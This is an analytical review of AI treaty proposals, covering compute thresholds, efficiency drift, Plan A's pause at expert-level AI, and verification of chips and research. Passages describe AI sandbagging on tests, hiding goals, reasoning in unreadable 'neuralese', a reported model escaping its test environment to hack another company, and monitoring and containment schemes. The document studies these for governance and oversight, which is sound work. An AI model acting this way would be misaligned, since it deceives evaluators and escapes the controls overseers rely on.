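*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the white paper that recommends compute limits over capability tests, proposes banning training above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both propose banning it above 10²⁷ FLOP and requiring licences above 10²⁵ FLOP.

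| Ban above | Proposed in | H100s needed to reach it in a month | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | About 1,000 | A third of DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | About 10,000 | About half of GPT-4 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,000,000 | Nearly 50 times GPT-4 |

The chip numbers assume that each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers.

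A limit of 10²⁴ would stop developers from repeating even V3's training run, which is now two years old. A limit of 10²⁵ would allow V3 but not GPT-4, the first model known to exceed that level. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025.

A limit of 10²⁷ might still come close to a freeze. Sevilla and Roldán, whose work Scher and colleagues cite, found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest training runs reached 10²⁷ between mid-2025 and early 2026. The leading American companies do not publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which ones would be over the limit.

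The thousandfold gap between the proposals mostly reflects disagreement about how much risk to accept, since no experiment has shown where danger begins. A lower limit leaves more room for error but rules out more models that would be useful.

Two of the proposals also limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* would ban computing above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equal to about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would allow ten times as much. A system running constantly at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take more than three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take less than four months. A speed limit would therefore give inspectors more time to catch an illegal run. It could also restrict how intensively someone runs a finished model, which a limit on total training compute does not.

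### How a fixed limit drifts

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years, a developer who stays within a cap *C* can train a model as capable as one that would have needed

C × rᵗ

with the original methods. The number in the treaty stays the same, but what it allows keeps growing.

| Yearly gain (r) | What a 10²⁴ cap allows after 5 years, in original terms | Time until the cap must fall to 10²² to hold capability still |
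|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 17.5 years |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10²⁹ | 2 years |

With *r* at 3, a training run at the cap after five years would achieve as much as a run with 243 times the compute at the start, which is more than ten times what GPT-4 used. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by then. That is below the draft's monitoring threshold, and an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do that much computation in three days.

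The margin in the draft is also small by this measure. The limit is a third of the compute V3 needed, so if training efficiency triples each year, developers could match V3 within the limit by late 2025, about a year after DeepSeek trained it. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, they could not do so until early 2029.

### How fast methods improve

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that compared language models built between 2012 and 2023. The estimates Barnett collected range from threefold to sixtyfold. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their figure leaves out much of the later training that teaches models to reason and use tools. This may partly explain why other estimates are higher.

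*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that the gains behind this average depend strongly on scale. The earlier work implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, they found less than a tenfold gain, and adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. Even a hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year, so methods for training small models have improved much more slowly than the headline rate suggests.

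This somewhat favors a cap, because part of the measured progress came from developers using new methods at ever larger scales, which a cap would prevent. Progress under a cap may therefore be slower than the measured rate.

But 10²⁴ FLOP is far more than the small experiments used, and a new design with a similar advantage could achieve much of that advantage within the limit. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues worry especially about such jumps because governments might get almost no warning of a single discovery, whereas they would have plenty of warning if progress continued at a steady threefold rate.

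AI itself could also change the rate. The August 2025 paper said that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much. That is harder to assume now that Amodei wants a waiting period before new models help to build their successors. The draft lets people keep running existing models, so they could use them to look for more efficient methods that would undermine the cap. Governments should probably not count on a rate below threefold unless they also manage to restrict research.

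### Gains that the count misses

Some ways of improving a model add little or nothing to its training compute. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains some of the large model's ability without repeating the large model's training.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, a word or piece of a word. Further training of a model with 32 billion parameters on four billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would therefore take

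6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the monitoring threshold. The powerful models that remain in use under the draft could all serve as teachers.

Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written, creates a similar gap. A developer might have a model attempt millions of mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train a new model on them. The draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which generating the solutions does not do. A developer could therefore apparently use 10²⁵ FLOP to produce excellent data and then train within the 10²⁴ limit. The list of approved methods covers how developers generate data, so inspectors could object to training runs above 10²² FLOP, but not to smaller ones.

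The training limits do not count inference either, so developers could still improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer. The paper acknowledges that the reasoning models OpenAI began releasing in 2024 may be an early sign that its approach will weaken. The technical body would watch for new methods of improving the performance of old models, but the draft has few means of stopping people from using those methods.

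The last gap is distributed training, in which a developer splits one run among computers in different places. A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they lost no efficiency. Ordinary internet connections would make them much slower. The run would also be illegal, because the draft treats any chips networked for a joint task as a single cluster. But a hundred small sites are harder to find than a large one, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to get harder as the compute needed for a violation falls.

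### Lowering the limit and restricting research

The simplest answer to drift is to lower the thresholds as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would require consensus between the United States and China, which they present as a safeguard because neither could relax the limits alone. The same rule would stop either country from tightening them alone for more than 30 days. Since a fixed threshold allows more capable AI as methods improve, a government that wanted more capable AI could veto every reduction instead of cheating or proposing a higher limit.

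Negotiators could avoid this by scheduling automatic cuts in advance, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-damaging chemicals, and requiring consensus to stop them. But they would have to guess the rate of progress, and a wrong guess would make the limit too loose or too strict.

Lowering the limit also becomes impractical after a while. If methods keep improving, governments will eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. The authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They therefore want to slow the improvement itself by restricting research on:

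- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- better AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them

The technical body would classify such work as either controlled, meaning researchers could continue it under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. Governments would check compliance largely through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers.

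If the research restrictions cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the main limit would have to fall to 10²² FLOP after more than seventeen years instead of about four. So a treaty that limited compute but not research would probably need major revision within a few years, while one that restricted both might last much longer.

The restrictions would be hard to apply, though. A better way to train a chemistry model may also work for a general model, and researchers often cannot know this until they try it. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public. The paper cites an American precedent, the law that treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. But the paper also notes that American courts have never settled whether applying that law to private citizens is constitutional. AI research is far more widespread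 than nuclear weapons design was in 1946, when Congress passed the law.

### Costs, lost benefits and abuse of power

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on companies and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets during inspections. The financial cost could be very large. Basu reports that in September 2026, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors are paying for future models, most of which a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid.

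The lost benefits are harder to estimate. People would keep today's models, and the exceptions for medicine and other applications would preserve some progress. But a general model that is better at science might help with many diseases at once, and the draft is meant to prevent that kind of general improvement.

Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to the United States stopping alone, which Scher and colleagues estimate would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up. The objection is weaker against a treaty that also binds China, provided each side can detect the other's cheating.

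Amodei also believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. The commentator thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. MIRI thinks that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it. This disagreement about risk is the main one behind the dispute over the cap's downsides. If Amodei is right, the cap would sacrifice enormous benefits to avoid a manageable risk. If MIRI is right, a cap would be worth having even if its downsides were very large.

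Critics also fear abuse of power. The treaty would concentrate AI chips in monitored sites, and governments would keep track of where certain researchers worked. The authors admit that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers. They suggest narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries, and argue that the present course is more dangerous because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is distant or impossible, the treaty would create the surveillance without preventing anything worse.

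The treaty would also divide power unequally between countries. Only the United States and China would have votes on the council at first, and their inspectors could refuse any training run above 10²² FLOP in any member country. Either could use this power to hold back a competitor's ordinary commercial model. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. The draft also authorises members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the facilities of any state that they credibly believe is building superintelligence. The council would review such attacks, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

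## A proposed pause at the level of top human experts

*AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, puts the ceiling on AI's abilities, whereas Scher and colleagues settled for a limit on training compute. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, ended with superintelligence causing either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do instead.

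In this account, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the United States and China slow its development.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments agree to locate their AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit |
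| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time |
| Around 2035 | Progress stops at AI that matches or beats top human experts |
| Around 2040 | Development resumes, if researchers have made AI trustworthy enough |

### Why the pause comes at that level

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, explained the choice in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He describes the paused AI as about as good as a top human expert at basically every profession, but not substantially better. He calls this a "sweet spot" because such AI would be weak enough to control but strong enough to transform the economy.

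The AIs would work in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies would watch them and report anything suspicious to people, while testers kept trying to defeat these defences. Kokotajlo thinks the defences can work at human level because an expert can still judge whether an AI has done a task properly. The authors do not expect them to work on a superintelligence.

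The AIs held at this level would also do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest, expert-level AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years.

If they had not solved it by 2040, governments could extend the pause. But Astral Codex Ten gives reasons not to wait much longer than necessary. The agreement would probably fall apart eventually, a secret project might catch up, and better chips and methods would let people train dangerous models on ordinary university hardware. The world would also still face other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that safe AI might reduce.

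### The chips that nobody finds

The authors estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help locate many of the rest. Ordinary devices matter much less. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that training a single frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

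The remaining 1.5 per cent matters because a government could gather its hidden chips in one secret project. Plan A includes a branch in which China builds one under a hydroelectric power station, with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that computing power is used for AI research. The secret project would have about one two-hundredth as much computing power as that research uses.

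The authors calculate that such a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader asked why it would take so long if the leading companies were only about a year from superintelligence when the pause began. A reply on the authors' behalf, in the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, says the project would be short of compute, with about a thirtieth of what the leading developers had before the deal. If progress slowed in exact proportion, one year's work would take 30 years. A shorter estimate is reasonable because the project could copy whatever the legal ones published.

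The same reply gives about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project reaches the ceiling undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by then. By these estimates, politics is a much bigger threat to the ceiling than hidden chips. The figures are best guesses, and *Additional research for Plan A* lists secret projects as a subject that needs more work.

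Kokotajlo answers people who think a small project could move much faster by arguing that if 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months with the data centres they already have. That would make a deal more urgent but also make the ceiling harder to keep.

### How anyone would know that a model had reached the ceiling

An inspector can count chips or weigh uranium, but no instrument measures whether an AI is as good as a top expert. Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, but these become less informative as models improve. The evaluation group METR produces one of the best-known measures, the length of the software tasks that AIs can complete on their own. Kokotajlo says this measure is now hard to interpret because models have reached the top of METR's scale.

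Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Suppose a model scores 75 per cent with a standard setup and 95 per cent with a setup its developer has adapted for it. If a treaty set the ceiling at 85 per cent, the model would exceed it only when tested with the developer's setup.

Two models can also have the same score without being equally useful. A benchmark of short tasks with clear answers provides only weak evidence of whether a model can run a project for months or decide which projects are worth doing. A regulator who relied on such a benchmark might treat a model that is only good at tests as equal to one that could do an expert's job.

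A model's abilities are uneven. Kokotajlo said in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable might already beat the best humans at some tasks, though definitely not at everything. If the ceiling is expert level at basically every profession, a model reaches it only when its weakest skills reach that level. By then it could be far beyond any human at hacking or AI research, two of the abilities that make AI dangerous. It is unclear how developers would hold back the strong skills while the weak ones improved.

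### Why a test gives only a lower bound

An honest test result shows that a model can do at least this much, with these instructions and tools and in this amount of time. The methods that improve a model after training can also improve it after a test, and even simple repetition can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of 20, and a program can recognise the right answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

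1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A tester who allowed one attempt per problem would record a success rate of about 5 per cent, even though a user who made more attempts could reach 92 per cent.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might arrange this to stay under the ceiling, or a model might do it on its own if training had given it goals that a high score would threaten. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take years, and one of his main reasons is that a clever AI with the wrong goals could hide them until it no longer needed to.

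Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning that a model writes down. Kokotajlo argues that a model that has to reason through written notes will find it much harder to hide a complicated plan. But he expects that developers may move to "neuralese" designs, in which a model passes internal representations instead of words to later steps of its reasoning. These designs could be more efficient, but evaluators could no longer simply read the notes. One argument for a slowdown is that developers could keep using designs with readable notes, even if they are less efficient.

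Cheating produces the opposite error, a score that overstates the skill being tested. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers, though the break-in did show considerable skill at hacking.

In addition to using scores, Plan A would have developers publish the records of what happens in their training data centres, so that rival companies, academics and foreign governments could look for dangerous work. Customers' use of finished models would stay private. Each government would regulate its own companies. If the other government thought a project too dangerous, it could protest, impose tariffs or, in an extreme case, destroy chips. In practice, the ceiling would be the level of AI that neither government feared enough to stop.

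A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how such a ceiling could be breached. An Indian company publishes a method that makes its model smoother to use. Academics feel that the model has also become cleverer, but the standard benchmarks do not show it. The American regulator has only 200 staff and is busy with other complaints. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody wants a diplomatic fight. Kokotajlo's greatest concern about Plan A is similar. He worries that regulators will approve something dangerous.

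### More copies of the same AI

During the pause, each AI would stay about equally capable, but people could run more copies, and run them faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo expects the number of copies to grow as quickly as factories can make chips and robots, doubling once or twice a year. From 2035 to 2040, the number would grow 32-fold if it doubled once a year, or about 1,000-fold if it doubled twice a year.

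At first these AIs would be a small part of the workforce. Once they outnumbered people, the economy would grow roughly as fast as the number of AIs. In the scenario, the economy is already growing by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. The government supports everyone else with a "citizen's dividend".

Governments in the scenario find this growth so destabilising that they limit it to about one doubling a year, using tradable permits for compute and robots. They therefore limit the quantity of AI as well as its capability. The naval powers made a similar change in 1930, when they set totals for cruisers after eight years of limiting only the size of each ship.

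Even a freeze at 2026 capabilities would leave a lot of room for change. Kokotajlo guesses that over 20 years, as companies learned to use them, existing models alone would transform the world about as much as the internet did. Semafor agrees that current models could drive years of growth, given enough data centres.

The extra chips, which the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", would also shorten the breakout time. Kokotajlo gives the example of developers who are a year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033 they would have so much more compute that they might be only a month away if the deal collapsed.

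Plan A proposes making the new chips easy for the other side to destroy. Each country's chips might stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory.

Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy a rival's chips would deter cheating as well as nuclear weapons deter attack. A country that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own chips, and it might put up with a violation to protect an economy that had come to depend on AI. Kokotajlo replies that the damage to both sides is deliberate, because governments should not be able to use the threat in ordinary trade disputes. That is a good reason, but a country could still cheat in many small steps, each too minor to justify carrying out the threat.

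### Whether to pause lower, or limit chips instead

Some critics think the proposed level is far too high. Mitchell Porter, commenting on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, expects that millions of expert-level AIs would lead to superintelligence within a few years. The authors' side asked who would build it, since legal research would be public and a secret project would have little compute. Porter answered that people would lose control of so many brilliant agents however strict the rules were. The 10 per cent estimate does not settle this, because it covers secret projects run by people, while Porter is worried about AIs in the approved data centres.

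According to Kokotajlo, researchers at MIRI expect things to go wrong even before AI reaches expert level, because officials will approve models that only seem trustworthy. Another commenter would stop general AI progress as soon as possible and let AI's 2026 abilities spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years.

Plan A's fallback, if its control measures turn out not to work at expert level, is for governments to pause at a lower level where they do. This is sensible as long as somebody notices the failure in time, which is hard if the models conceal it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, but he supports it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

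Other critics accept the general approach but would limit chips more and methods less. Plan A allows enormous growth in computing power while regulators hold back new methods. One commenter estimates that tight limits on compute supply alone could gain 15 to 30 years. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that such a version would be easier to enforce. It would also leave less computing power available for rapid AI progress if the deal failed.

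Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with that version, but gives several reasons for preferring his own:

- Governments can destroy chips, but nobody can make the world forget a better method.
- New methods are more likely than extra chips to break the techniques that keep AI under control.
- A safer kind of AI might need ten times as much compute, which developers could afford only if they had kept building data centres.

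The first reason is the strongest, since Iran's engineers also kept their knowledge under the 2015 deal. But it assumes that regulators can hold methods back. The critic who imagined the Indian company thinks regulators could at most halve the pace of progress, and would rather dismantle the chip factories, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo thinks dismantling them is plausibly as good as Plan A. His main reservation is that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner much more power if everybody else had given theirs up.

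### The politics, and the AIs themselves

Semafor compares Plan A to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The plan's authors also consider it unlikely, and put the chance that governments will carry out Plan A, or something like it, at between 5 and 20 per cent.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections to the deal with China. China might refuse any agreement that preserved the American lead, and the United States might refuse one that gave it up. Japan's resentment of its smaller share of warships suggests that this problem is serious. One critic points out that a deal could make ordinary Chinese people richer while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to sign it. Plan A's defenders reply that China's leaders are losing the race, and could lose their power or even their lives if the United States built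 superintelligence first.

Mowshowitz adds that agreements often look impossible until a crisis makes them attractive, and that few people in January 2020 expected governments to impose long lockdowns. The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises give this some support. In three or four of about 100 games, governments responded to an AI's escape by agreeing to shut AI down and restart it slowly, though the United States, China or both also kept a secret project going. Kokotajlo now regrets that the scenario contains no serious American regulation before the deal. He told Lawfare that China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already begun to restrain its own companies.

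*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay by the Algorism project, considers what the pause would mean for the AIs. It credits Plan A with taking their welfare more seriously than any comparable proposal. The AIs could receive payment and refuse unpleasant tasks, and people would preserve old models instead of deleting them. But the essay objects that these protections serve mainly to make the AIs cooperate. Plan A's main text works out the economics of holding minds equal to top human experts in place for years, but does not address whether doing so is right.

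Algorism does not argue that the pause would be wrong, or that intelligence alone entitles an AI to authority. Nobody has established whether AIs at the level of top human experts would have interests that could be harmed. If they did, making more copies would increase both the harm and the economic output, and extending the pause would also prolong their confinement.

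## Checking a limit on AI: chips, workloads and research

The draft treaty's limit on training compute and Plan A's ceiling on ability both depend on governments knowing where AI chips are and what people do with them. Inspectors would have to count the chips, search for undeclared sites, confirm what the declared chips are running, and look for forbidden research. They could start using some of the methods immediately, but others exist only in research papers.

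| Task | Usable now | Partly developed | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Factory and sales records, visits, cameras | Public estimates of who owns the chips | Chips that prove their own location, an international register |
| Find undeclared sites | Satellites, electricity records, informants | Software that recognises data centres from above | International search warrants |
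| Confirm what chips are running | Inspectors on site, switching chips off | Re-running a sample of a model's answers | Security processors and licences built into chips |
| Detect forbidden research | Interviews, informants, resident auditors | AI tools that review code | Review of large training runs for new methods |

### Counting the chips

New AI chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre.

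Inspectors could also compare the companies' records, since a packaging plant that reports 10,000 finished chips should have bought a matching amount of memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because there are only a handful of factories. A secret factory for frontier chips is not yet a realistic worry because it would be too large and complex to hide. Barnett warns that tracking would become much harder if production spread to more companies, or if someone invented a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories, though the second possibility is speculative.

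Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for.

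If governments could locate 98.5 per cent of the chips, as Plan A estimates, only about 300,000 would be missing. Governments can demand tax and customs records that outside researchers never see, so Plan A's figure is possible, but the public evidence does not yet support it. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

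In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) compare two ways to confirm a chip's location. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspections could begin immediately, but only if the host country let the inspectors in.

Alternatively, a chip could answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner may prefer this method to a visit because it reveals only a rough location. However, each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and today's chips probably do not protect such keys well enough against a determined government.

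### Looking for undeclared sites

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is often the best clue from outside, though this clue disappears as the site gets smaller.

| Size of site | Power | What shows from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days |
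| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

The times assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip estimate is based on it alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

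Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hidden site of the smaller size would also look like any of several million ordinary business customers. Inspectors would need the local power company's help to check its records, but they can use satellites without anyone's permission.

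These estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government is actively concealing it, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

The draft treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore far too low for satellites to enforce, because a site with 1,000 H100s could reach it in a month. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on searches for buildings. If every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement. That search would still matter a great deal, because inspectors who miss hidden sites check only the chips that countries choose to show them. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus more on known facilities than on finding unknown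 ones.

### Confirming what declared chips are running

Training and inference can use the same chips, but the chips communicate differently. Thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, while a small group of chips answers each inference request and sends out little more than text.

Scher and Thiergart favour a limit on data traffic for this reason. A group of 128 chips, for example, could communicate quickly with each other but send only a little data outside the group, enough for text but too little for efficient training with other groups. Engineers could probably impose this limit with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see the developer's code. Measuring the chips' power use would be even less intrusive, but it probably could not reliably identify what the chips were doing if a government wanted to disguise it.

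Developers could also log everything their chips do, and inspectors could re-run a random sample to check the log. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, and re-running a false entry always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the log's entries are false, a random sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking the entries therefore takes fairly little work, but inspectors also have to make sure that nothing is missing from the log. Performing 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so even 1 per cent left unexplained would be enough for a forbidden training run.

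The re-running also has to happen on computers that both countries trust not to leak the developer's secrets. Nobody has built such a facility for rival governments to share.

Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, asked how accurate these checks would have to be to slow training substantially. He concluded that inspectors would have to meet at least one of these standards:

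- Account for more than 95 per cent of the computation or memory in the declared servers.
- Erase the servers' memory every few minutes, so that no undeclared model can build up there.
- Re-run answers so accurately that less than 0.01 per cent of the data leaving a server could be anything except the declared model's output.

Re-running a calculation is an imperfect check because the results can vary slightly between runs. Existing prototypes leave about 1 per cent of the output unexplained, so they would need to become 100 times more precise.

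Clymer chose the 95 per cent standard partly because a country might keep about 5 per cent of its chips at secret sites anyway, and a smaller amount of secret work on declared servers would add little. That standard makes sense for an agreement meant to slow frontier training, but it would be too loose for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since 5 per cent of a year's computing at the 10,000-chip data centre is enough for six training runs of that size.

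When Clymer first wrote, he knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards. In a later note, he expected someone to build prototypes of some of the methods within months. He thought strict checks could slow training for at least a year with present methods, but might not if AIs were quickly inventing new ones. He had studied the question for about a week, so his figures are better used as targets for engineers than as terms for a treaty.

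Engineers could also build controls into the chips themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that works only while it holds a current licence. The chip generates a random number, an authority signs a licence for that number, and the chip checks the signature against a key built permanently into its circuits. Because the number changes each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. In the paper's example, each chip has about 1,000 locks that work this way, and each lock needs two licences a day. If the authority suspected a violation, it could stop issuing licences.

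*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many problems because it also stops harmless work on the same system. It adds that existing designs mostly guard against people who should not have the chip and rarely address a dangerous model already running on it. Scher and Thiergart describe a more selective device, a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip that could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

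A ceiling on ability, as in Plan A, would also require inspectors to know that the model they tested was the one in use. Some chips can already run programs in a sealed area that protects both the developer's model and the inspector's test. Simple versions may be enough for companies, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch off any chips whose use they cannot determine, and keep checking that those chips stay off. This is reliable, but idle chips are expensive, so governments have a strong reason to develop better checks.

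A government could practise checking limits on its own companies before a treaty exists. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research to make AI more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. Under the proposal, companies would then shift compute from this research to serving customers and safety work. An auditor with legal powers over a company has an easier job than an inspector in a rival country, but would need many of the same tools.

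### Detecting forbidden research

A fixed limit on compute allows more capable AI as methods improve, so the draft treaty would also ban some research. Much of that research needs little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's earlier finding that about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft treaty lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without registering them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight.

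Other features of the research make it easier to detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to learn which ideas were worth pursuing. Few people could advance the frontier, probably tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

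The paper lists 28 possible measures. Governments could look for secret projects by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers, obtaining international search warrants and rewarding whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

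At known AI companies, auditors could work on site full time, as American nuclear regulators have at power plants since 1978. AI tools could review the companies' code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If the treaty is working, models should hardly improve, so a sudden gain would justify an investigation, though it wouldn't prove a violation.

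Another measure would require developers who train models on monitored clusters to submit their training code for review. A secret group that had discovered a better training method might want to use it on a large monitored cluster because it had too few hidden chips. Reviewers could then notice that the method was new. They would not see the code if the group trained its model entirely at secret sites.

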